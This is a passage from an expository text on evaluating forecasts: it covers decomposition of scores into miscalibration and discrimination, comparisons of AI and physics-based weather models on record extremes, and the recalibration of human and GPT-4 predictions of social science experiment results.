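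The test for equal DSC compares the two forecasters' recalibrated losses case by case. Each DSC is the loss of the same constant forecast minus the forecaster's recalibrated loss, so the constant forecast's loss cancels in the difference.

Estimating the lines doesn't change the standard error in large samples. This is because each line minimizes the average loss, and near the minimum a small change in a or b barely changes that loss.

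This argument fails if both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. The stated and recalibrated losses are then almost the same in every case, and they differ only because of errors in estimating a and b. As we saw, the apparent MCB follows a generalised chi-squared distribution, so the normal distribution in step 4 gives the wrong p-value. The same problem affects DSC when neither forecaster has any information.

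Two MCBs can be equal because both are zero or because both are positive and the same size. To reject equality, the test has to rule out both possibilities. Dimitriadis and Puke therefore also test each forecaster separately for an MCB of zero, which gives p₁ and p₂. If p₊ is the p-value from step 4, the final p-value is

the larger of p₊ and 2 · min(p₁, p₂), or 1 if that is above 1.

The factor of 2 accounts for the two chances to find miscalibration. Suppose p₊ is 0.03. If p₁ is 0.40 and p₂ is 0.01, the final p-value is 0.03. If p₂ is 0.20 instead, the final p-value rises to 0.40, because there is no good evidence that either forecaster is miscalibrated.

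In simulations with 500 cases and squared error, the tests rejected a true hypothesis no more often than they should, and sometimes much less often. When the forecasters differed in only one component, the test for that component detected the difference more often than a test of total losses, which also include noise from the other component. For 1% quantiles, the DSC test sometimes rejected a true hypothesis too often, which is not surprising because 500 days contain only about five breaches.

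On the market data, GARCH's weaker discrimination in forecasting the variance was statistically significant.

### Professional and consumer forecasts of inflation

Dimitriadis and Puke also compared one-year-ahead forecasts of US consumer price inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the University of Michigan's survey of consumers. Over 154 quarters from 1982 to 2020, the professionals' squared error was lower, but not significantly so (p = 0.284). Earlier studies had found the same.

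The decomposition showed that the two surveys were about equally well calibrated, but that the professionals had significantly higher DSC (p = 0.037). The Michigan consumers' DSC was not significantly different from zero, so even after recalibration their forecasts might have been no more accurate than forecasting average inflation every time.

This is unsurprising, since professionals follow the economy for a living. But the evidence is moderate, because the p-value of 0.037 is not far below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the sample ends before the high inflation of 2021 and 2022, when forecasters had the most variation to predict.

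### Record-breaking weather

Studies disagree about how well AI models forecast extreme weather. One, led by Zhongwei Zhang, concluded that physics-based models are better at predicting record-breaking weather, while others found AI models equally good or slightly better. To find out why the results differed, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues compared one physics-based model, the European Centre's high-resolution model (HRES), with three AI models, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026).

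All four started from the same estimate of the atmosphere, and the team checked them against the same later estimates. The forecasts began at 708 times in 2022 and looked between one and ten days ahead. A record was a temperature or wind speed beyond anything seen at that place in that calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The ranking depended on the score:

- **Squared error on record cases only.** HRES was generally best for heat, cold and wind at all lead times.
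- **Threshold-weighted squared error on all cases.** This counts only errors that involve values beyond the record. At longer lead times HRES did much worse than all three AI models, and Aurora was generally best.
- **A "potential" score, computed after recalibration.** HRES was best at short lead times, but no longer consistently ahead of the AI models.

The first score has a well-known flaw. It ignores every day on which no record occurred, so a forecaster who predicts records all the time pays nothing for false alarms. The figures for heat records show why this matters:

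| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that did not happen | Records forecast per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES missed the fewest records partly because it forecast so many. The threshold-weighted score, by contrast, penalises false alarms more than misses of the same size. If the record is 40 °C, a forecast of 38 °C on a day that reaches 42 °C receives a penalty of 4, while a forecast of 42 °C on a day that reaches 38 °C receives 12, although the ordinary squared error is 16 in both cases. False alarms made up 86% of HRES's score for heat, while misses made up most of Aurora's. A city that would rather open cooling centres unnecessarily than be unprepared for a heatwave should not choose a model by this score.

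Biegert and colleagues then used isotonic regression to split the threshold-weighted score into miscalibration (MCB) and discrimination (DSC). DSC was similar for all four models, with Pangu-Weather lowest. The differences between models came mainly from MCB, which rose steeply with lead time for HRES. So the models contained roughly the same information about records, and the scores differed mostly in how they penalised different errors of scale.

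HRES is miscalibrated largely because it is built to simulate one possible course of the weather, which should vary about as much as real weather does. As we saw, calibrated forecasts must vary less than the outcomes. The miscalibration gets worse at longer lead times, where the forecasts are less correlated with the outcomes. AI models trained to minimize squared error learn to predict averages, which vary less. Someone who wants a realistic simulation of a storm rather than the best single number may still prefer HRES.

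The finding that the forecasts contain similar information is less certain than the finding that their calibration differs. Biegert and colleagues fitted the recalibration on the same cases they scored, and they did not estimate the uncertainty in MCB and DSC. They also checked the forecasts against estimates from the European Centre's own system, which may slightly favour HRES.

### Potential scores

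The potential score in this comparison comes from Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*. It turns each single-number forecast into a full probability distribution before scoring it:

1. For every value z, use isotonic regression to estimate the probability that the outcome exceeds z, given the forecast. Together these probabilities form a distribution for each case.
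2. Compute the Brier score of these probabilities for each z and add them up over all z. The result is called the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).
3. Average over the cases.

The recalibration is fitted to the same cases used to compute the score, so the potential CRPS is the error after recalibration, equal to UNC − DSC. It is zero if higher forecasts never have lower outcomes and equal forecasts always have equal outcomes. Applying a strictly increasing transformation to the forecasts does not change it.

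A simulation by Gneiting and colleagues shows the purpose. Four forecasters all know the same thing about the coming weather, the value of a variable W, but they report different numbers. These are their results over 10,000 cases:

| Reports | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Loss for the 90% quantile | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 | 3.52 |
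| The mean outcome given W | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| The median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| The 90% quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 3.52 |

The forecasters are equally informed, but a different one wins on each of the first three scores. If they had known in advance which loss would be used, they could all have reported the best number for it. Gneiting and colleagues think it is better in principle to announce the loss beforehand. They offer the potential score for cases where that would be unfair, such as when one model can be trained on the announced loss and a physics-based model cannot.

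One objection to a potential score is that it credits forecasters with a correction they did not make. Someone who uses the forecasts as stated still gets the uncorrected errors. The score also gives forecasters no credit for the useful work of reporting numbers that need little correction.

The strength of this objection depends on whether someone will make the correction. Weather services normally correct model output before publishing it, so it is reasonable for them to judge a model by its corrected output. Gneiting and colleagues also found that HRES's potential CRPS closely matched the actual CRPS of the European Centre's ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. The potential CRPS was somewhat too optimistic one day ahead and too pessimistic at seven and ten days. They had expected this, because fitting the correction to the same cases that are scored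 makes the potential score look better, while the ensemble has extra information that matters more at longer lead times.

But the correction may not work on new data. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) fitted it to forecasts from 2018 and 2019 and applied it to forecasts from 2020. For the most extreme 1% of values, both HRES and Pangu-Weather scored worse than their potential, and these gaps were larger than the difference between the two models. For air pressure one day ahead, the scores were about six times as high as the potential scores. The ranking mostly stayed the same, with Pangu-Weather generally ahead.

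The correction failed completely for records because the fitted distributions contain only values that occurred in the fitting data, so they give a new record a probability of zero. Both models then received the same score, whatever they had forecast. Their potential scores for records had differed, but no user could have obtained the better model's advantage with this method. A straight line can extend beyond past outcomes, if we assume that the relationship stays straight there.

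Comparing probability forecasts avoids much of the difficulty. Gneiting and colleagues point out that every proper score gives forecasters of whole distributions the same goal, so the choice of training loss matters much less. In a comparison of this kind, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that AI models clearly beat the European Centre's ensemble on extreme heat, including record-breaking heat, in every region and at every lead time they examined. This held whether or not the ensemble's forecasts had been corrected. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports that probabilistic AI systems also did better across most variables and lead times, even for events beyond local historical records.

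### When one forecaster is better for every user

A higher DSC means more information under one particular loss, so users who face different decisions may still disagree about which forecaster they prefer. Suppose Dora and Eli are calibrated forecasters in a place where it rains on half the days. Dora says 20% on half the days and 80% on the other half. Eli says 0% on a quarter of the days, 100% on another quarter and 50% on the rest. Eli has the better Brier score, 0.125 against 0.16, and therefore the higher DSC.

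Now take users who lose 100 if it rains and they are unprotected. They pay for protection whenever the forecast makes it worthwhile. Their average daily cost is:

| Price of protection | With Dora's forecasts | With Eli's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 35 | 37.5 |

Which forecaster is better depends on the price a user pays for protection. When protection is cheap, Dora's forecasts are never low enough to justify skipping it, while Eli's are low enough on a quarter of days, which saves users the price on those days. When protection costs 50, Eli's forecasts of 50% don't help users decide on half the days, while Dora's always favor either buying protection or skipping it.

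In the 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one forecaster is at least as good as another for every user. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) gives a form of the condition for calibrated forecasters. It compares their averages of t − p over all days, for each threshold t between 0 and 1, where t − p counts as zero when the forecast p is above t. The first forecaster is at least as good for every user if and only if her average is at least as high as the second's at every t. At t = 0.1 Dora's average is 0 and Eli's is 0.025, but at t = 0.5 hers is 0.15 and his is 0.125, so they cannot be ranked.

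The condition always holds if one calibrated forecaster knows everything the other does and makes full use of it. If each forecaster knows something the other doesn't, they often can't be ranked, and the user has to choose between them based on how much each kind of error matters to that user.

Feng and colleagues put all decisions on a common scale and measure the distance between two forecasters as the largest advantage that either offers over the other in any decision. For calibrated forecasters, this distance is twice the largest difference between the averages above. Eli's largest advantage over Dora is 0.10, and hers over him is 0.05.

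Their measure also covers miscalibrated forecasters, assuming that users take the forecasts at face value. Miscalibration can then change how forecasters rank. Suppose Fay says 95% on days when the chance of rain is really 60%, and 5% on days when it is really 40%. She knows more than Ben, who always says 50%. But a user whose protection costs 80 would buy it on half the days if they followed Fay's forecasts, and would pay 60 a day on average, compared with 50 if they followed Ben's. If someone recalibrates Fay's forecasts to 60% and 40%, no user does worse with her than with Ben, and some do better.

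Recalibration doesn't always help. Feng and colleagues applied six common methods to language models' forecasts of weather and Bitcoin. Several made the forecasts less useful for some decisions in a substantial share of tasks, even when they lowered the calibration error.

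## Telling missing information from noise in the outcomes

Not all of the error left after recalibration is the forecaster's fault. Forecaster A's 5.76 may combine signal that she missed, errors in measuring the outcomes, and chance that nobody could have foreseen. The regression of outcomes on forecasts gives only their sum. An outside estimate of the measurement error gives an upper limit on the missed signal, and a second source of information can give a lower limit.

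### Subtracting known measurement error

Suppose the recorded outcome is y = t + e, where t is the true outcome and e is a measurement error with mean 0 and variance V. If e is unrelated to both t and the forecasts, then on average

recalibrated error = error against the true outcomes + V.

If V is 2, A's error against the true outcomes is 5.76 − 2 = 3.76. Some of that may be chance, so the missing signal is at most 3.76.

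Measurement error adds V to the loss of the stated, recalibrated and constant forecasts. On average, this raises UNC but leaves MCB and DSC unchanged, so it lowers r², the ratio of DSC to UNC. A's DSC of 10.24 is 64% of the recorded variance of 16 and 73% of the true variance of 14, so her forecasts have a correlation of 0.80 with the recorded outcomes and 0.86 with the true ones.

There are two common ways to estimate V. When every case has two independent measurements, V is half the average squared difference between the two. When the outcomes are estimates, such as the effects found in experiments, V is the average of their squared standard errors. For example, standard errors of 1 and 3 give a V of 5, whereas squaring the average standard error would wrongly give 4.

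Subtracting all of V makes the missing signal look too small if the forecaster shares the measurement error. For example, a statistical office and a forecaster may both rely on the same faulty survey. The forecasts then follow part of e, so the recalibrated error contains less than V of noise. The result can also be negative in a small sample, because the recalibrated error and V are both estimates. It is best to subtract V from the out-of-sample error.

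How much this matters depends on the size of the studies. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had language models forecast 889 treatment effects from 39 papers. The papers reported preregistered studies that came out in 2026, after the models' training or knowledge cut-off. The best model had a mean squared error of 0.0218, in squared standard deviations of the outcome, and did substantially better than a forecast of zero for every effect.

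An effect estimated from two groups of m people each has a sampling variance of about 2/m in these units. With 100 people per group, the variance is 0.020, which would account for nearly all of the model's error. With 1,000 per group, it is 0.002, which would account for less than a tenth of the error. The same score could therefore come from a model that missed almost nothing or a great deal, depending on the group size.

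A few large misses also seem to account for most of this score. Normally distributed errors with a mean square of 0.0218 would have a median size of about 0.10 standard deviations, but the best model's median was 0.054. Either small, noisy studies or a few large effects that the model did not predict could produce this pattern. Comparing each miss with its study's standard error would help to distinguish these two explanations.

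### Adding a second forecast to the regression

We cannot tell missed signal from chance using one forecaster's record alone, so we need other information. Let g be a second forecast, or any variable available when the first forecast was made.

1. Cross-fit the regression of y on f.
2. Cross-fit the regression of y on f and g, with the same groups of cases left out.
3. Compare the two errors.

If the second error is lower by more than chance would explain, g contains information that the corrected forecast lacked. The comparison has to be out-of-sample, because even a useless g lowers the in-sample error.

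Forecaster B makes a good test case for A. His own error is 12, more than twice A's after recalibration. Whether he can help her depends on how closely his forecasts follow hers:

| Correlation between A's and B's forecasts | Error using both |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.83 |
| 0.4 | 5.14 |
| 0.625 | 5.76 |
| 0.8 | 4.89 |

These are population errors, which assume unlimited data for the fit. At a correlation of 0.2, B lowers the error by 1.93, so at least that much of A's 5.76 was information she could have had. With V = 2, the missing signal is between 1.93 and 3.76. At a correlation of 0.625, A's forecasts already contain what B knows about the outcome, so he doesn't lower the error.

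At 0.8 his forecasts are useful again, but they have a negative weight in the regression. They now resemble hers more than the knowledge of the outcome that the two share can explain, so they must contain some of her mistakes. Subtracting part of his forecast removes part of those mistakes.

A variable can improve a forecast even if it doesn't predict the outcome at all. Suppose a hotel manager forecasts next month's bookings. Her forecasts respond to real demand, and just as strongly to the weather on the day she writes them, which is unrelated to next month's bookings. Let bookings have a variance of 10, and let demand and weather each contribute a variance of 4 to her forecasts. After recalibration, her forecasts have an error of 8. A regression on the weather alone has an error of 10, no better than a constant. But a regression on both her forecasts and the weather has an error of 6,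 because it removes the weather's effect from her forecasts.

The accuracy of a second forecast g is a poor guide to whether it is worth adding to the first forecast f. Adding g reduces the mean squared error by the fraction q², where q is the correlation between g and the outcome after removing from each the part that f predicts. An excellent forecaster who reads the same reports as the first one may have a q of 0.

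### Why averaging can waste what the second forecaster knows

Averaging forecasts, a common way to combine them, is a weaker test than the regression. Satopää's *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* gives the example of two well-calibrated doctors. One looks only at a patient's scan and the other only at a blood test, and both put the probability of good health at 0.9. Someone who had seen both results would be more confident than either doctor, but every kind of average gives 0.9.

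The same thing happens with numerical forecasts. Suppose Gil is exactly as well informed as B but uses entirely separate information. If both forecast 7 when the mean outcome is 5, each has a reason to go up by 2, so the best combined forecast is 9. A regression on both forecasts would give each a weight of 1 and have an error of 8, compared with 10 for the plain average and 12 for either forecaster alone.

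Satopää proves that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts that draws on at least two of them is underconfident whenever they differ. The average gives shared information its proper weight but underweights what only one forecaster knows. A calibrated forecast varies more the more informed it is, so an efficient combination must vary at least as much as any forecast in it. Averaging B's and Gil's forecasts instead lowers the variance from 4 to 2. Recalibrating the average with a slope of 2 recovers the whole loss here because the two men deserve equal weights.

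If adding g brings no improvement, then this particular g has no linear information that the forecast lacks. The remaining error may still not be chance, but chance becomes a more likely explanation after several well-chosen additions have failed.

### GPT-4 and the results of social science experiments

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues rescaled and then combined human and language-model forecasts of social science experiments. Their 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 70 preregistered survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

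The researchers gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents, the text that participants had read, and the survey questions, and asked how such people would answer. They calculated the predicted effect as the difference between the simulated answers in two conditions, rather than asking GPT-4 for it directly. People also forecast the effects, and the researchers pooled their forecasts.

GPT-4's predictions had a root mean squared error of 10.9 percentage points. Multiplying them all by 0.56 cut this to 5.3. Only squared errors can be split into parts that add up, so the shares have to be worked out from the squares:

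| Forecast | Error as stated | Error rescaled | Squared, as stated | Squared, rescaled | Share due to scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.9 | 5.3 | 118.8 | 28.1 | 76% |
| People, pooled | 8.4 | 6.0 | 70.6 | 36.0 | 49% |
| Both combined | – | 4.7 | – | 22.1 | – |

Errors of scale made up about three-quarters of GPT-4's squared error and half of the squared error in people's forecasts. The people's original forecasts were clearly better than GPT-4's, but GPT-4's were slightly better after rescaling. The people's forecasts are therefore the better choice for a researcher who wants to know how large an effect will be and has no past results from which to estimate the rescaling factor.

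The human benchmark is demanding because averaging individual forecasts removes much of their noise. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, 208 academic experts forecast the effects of 15 treatments on how hard people worked at a task, and their average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts.

Combining the forecasts also gives a lower limit on how much signal each side was missing. Adding the people's forecasts lowered GPT-4's squared error from 28.1 to 22.1, so at least 21% of the error remaining after rescaling was signal that was in the people's forecasts but not in GPT-4's. Likewise, at least 39% of the people's remaining error was signal that was in GPT-4's forecasts but not in theirs.

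If all these figures refer to the same effects, they also show how similar the two forecasts' errors were. If the errors had been unrelated, a simple average of the two rescaled forecasts would have had an error of 4.0. The error of 4.7 implies a correlation of about 0.4 between their errors, apparently because some features of the experiments caused errors in both.

Overfitting probably explains little of this. Suppose the factor was fitted to the same effects used to score it, and each of the 70 experiments counts as only one independent case, which is a cautious assumption. With one fitted coefficient, an error of 5.3 on the fitted data would then rise to about 5.4 on new experiments. The combination has two coefficients, and its error would rise from 4.7 to about 4.8. A bigger worry is that 0.56 may not be the right factor for a different model or way of prompting.

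Simulated respondents do seem to exaggerate differences often. Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, written for the Pew Research Center, that they tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. These differences are between groups of people rather than experimental conditions, but a simulation that makes each group too uniform could easily exaggerate both kinds of difference.

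### Why the correction has no intercept

The sign of a treatment effect depends on which condition is called the control. If message X raises support by 10 points compared with message Y, then Y lowers it by 10 points compared with X. A correction should give the same result under either description.

Multiplying by 0.56 turns a prediction of +10 into +5.6 and −10 into −5.6, so the corrected advantage of X over Y is the same however the two are labeled. Adding an intercept of 1 would change those results to +6.6 and −4.6, and the corrected advantage would then depend on an arbitrary choice of labels. An intercept makes sense only if the labels mean something in every study, for instance if the control group always receives nothing and forecasters always overestimate the treatments' effects.

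The ordinary correlation has the same weakness. Three predicted effects of 8, 10 and 12 points, with actual effects of 6, 4 and 5, have a correlation of −0.5. Swapping the two conditions in the second experiment changes its prediction to −10 and its result to −4. The correlation then rises to 0.97, although the forecasts and experiments are the same. The best factor, Σf·y/Σf², is 0.48 both times, and the squared error after applying it is also unchanged. For effects with arbitrary signs, measures computed around zero are therefore safer than measures computed around the means.

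### Do not subtract the noise twice

The errors appear to be stated against the true effects, with the sampling noise in the experiments' measured effects already removed. The variance of that noise therefore should not be subtracted again from the 28.1.

The published numbers support this reading. If 0.56 is the least-squares factor, the squared error that it removed equals (1 − 0.56)² times the mean square of the predictions, which must then be about 469. The rescaled predictions account for 0.56² · 469 = 147, and the mean squared effect is 147 + 28 = 175. The correlation around zero is the square root of 147/175, or 0.92. Hewitt and colleagues report only 0.85 between predictions and measured effects, and noise in the measurements would lower the correlation in just this way. (Computing it around the means could also account for some of the gap.)

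If sampling noise explains the whole gap, the noise variance is also about 28. Subtracting it a second time would leave approximately zero, which would wrongly imply that GPT-4 had missed nothing. Adding human forecasts improves the predictions, so GPT-4 must have missed some information.

The predicted effects were typically 1.6 times as large as the actual effects, with root mean squares of 21.6 and 13.2 points. The factor of 0.56 shrinks the predictions by more than that (1/0.56 = 1.8) because it also includes the shrinkage that any forecaster with imperfect information needs. Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology who was not involved in the study, describes the predictions as around twice as big as the real results.

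### A narrow range of outcomes

The study's other main result is that GPT-4's correlations were lower in a second archive, which contained 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many treatments at once. Pooled expert forecasters achieved about the same correlations on this archive.

As with the forecasts of national product, the correlation depends on how much the outcomes vary. Suppose a calibrated forecaster always has an error variance of 4. If her forecasts have a variance of 16, the outcomes have a variance of 20 and r² is 0.8. With a forecast variance of 1, the outcome variance is 5 and r² falls to 0.2, even though she is just as accurate. Treatments in a megastudy often share an aim and an outcome, so their effects may well be closer together than those of 70 unrelated experiments. Experts' correlations were no better, as one would expect if the cases were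 harder for everyone, though GPT-4 and the experts might also lack the same knowledge.

A wider spread of outcomes can also raise a forecaster's correlation. The working paper reports a correlation of 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in GPT-4's training data. This is good evidence against memorisation, but it does not show that GPT-4 predicts unpublished studies better than the rest, because a wider spread of effects could also explain the higher correlation.

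The effect of a narrow range also depends on how the cases were selected. Selecting them by their forecasts changes r² but leaves the true recalibration line unchanged, at least if the relation is linear. The line does move if cases are selected by their outcomes. Suppose forecasts and outcomes are normally distributed and we keep only the cases in which B's outcome was above 5. The remaining outcomes average 8.2 and his forecasts for them average 5.8, so he looks far too pessimistic even though he is perfectly calibrated across all cases. An archive of published results can have this problem if journals prefer large effects, which is a good reason to collect preregistered studies whether or not they were published.

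### Pooling unlike studies

A correlation across many studies reflects two abilities: predicting which studies will find large effects, and predicting which treatments within a study will work best. For example, suppose two studies of equal size have average effects of 2 and 12, and the treatment effects within each have a variance of 4. A forecaster who predicts 2 for every treatment in the first study and 12 for every treatment in the second has a pooled correlation of 0.93, even though her forecasts don't help anyone choose between treatments in either study.

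Pooling can also hide information. A forecaster who ranks the treatments perfectly within each of two studies, but is 10 points too high in one and 10 too low in the other, may have a pooled correlation near zero. Fitting a separate intercept for each study would reveal the information in her forecasts.

To measure the ability to choose treatments, one can subtract each study's average from its forecasts and outcomes before running the regression. This also reduces the amount of noise to correct for. The effects in a megastudy are usually all measured against the same control group, so chance error in that group's average shifts them all by the same amount, and subtracting the study's average removes this shared error. If each group has 500 people, the sampling variance of an effect is 0.004 in the units used by Vivalt, but only about 0.002 of it affects comparisons between treatments.

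In *Predicting Experimental Results*, academic experts forecast the results of 15 treatments in one experiment more accurately than students and an online sample did, but they were no better at ranking the treatments. They apparently had a better sense of how large the effects would be, so a simple rescaling of the non-experts' forecasts might have closed much of the gap.
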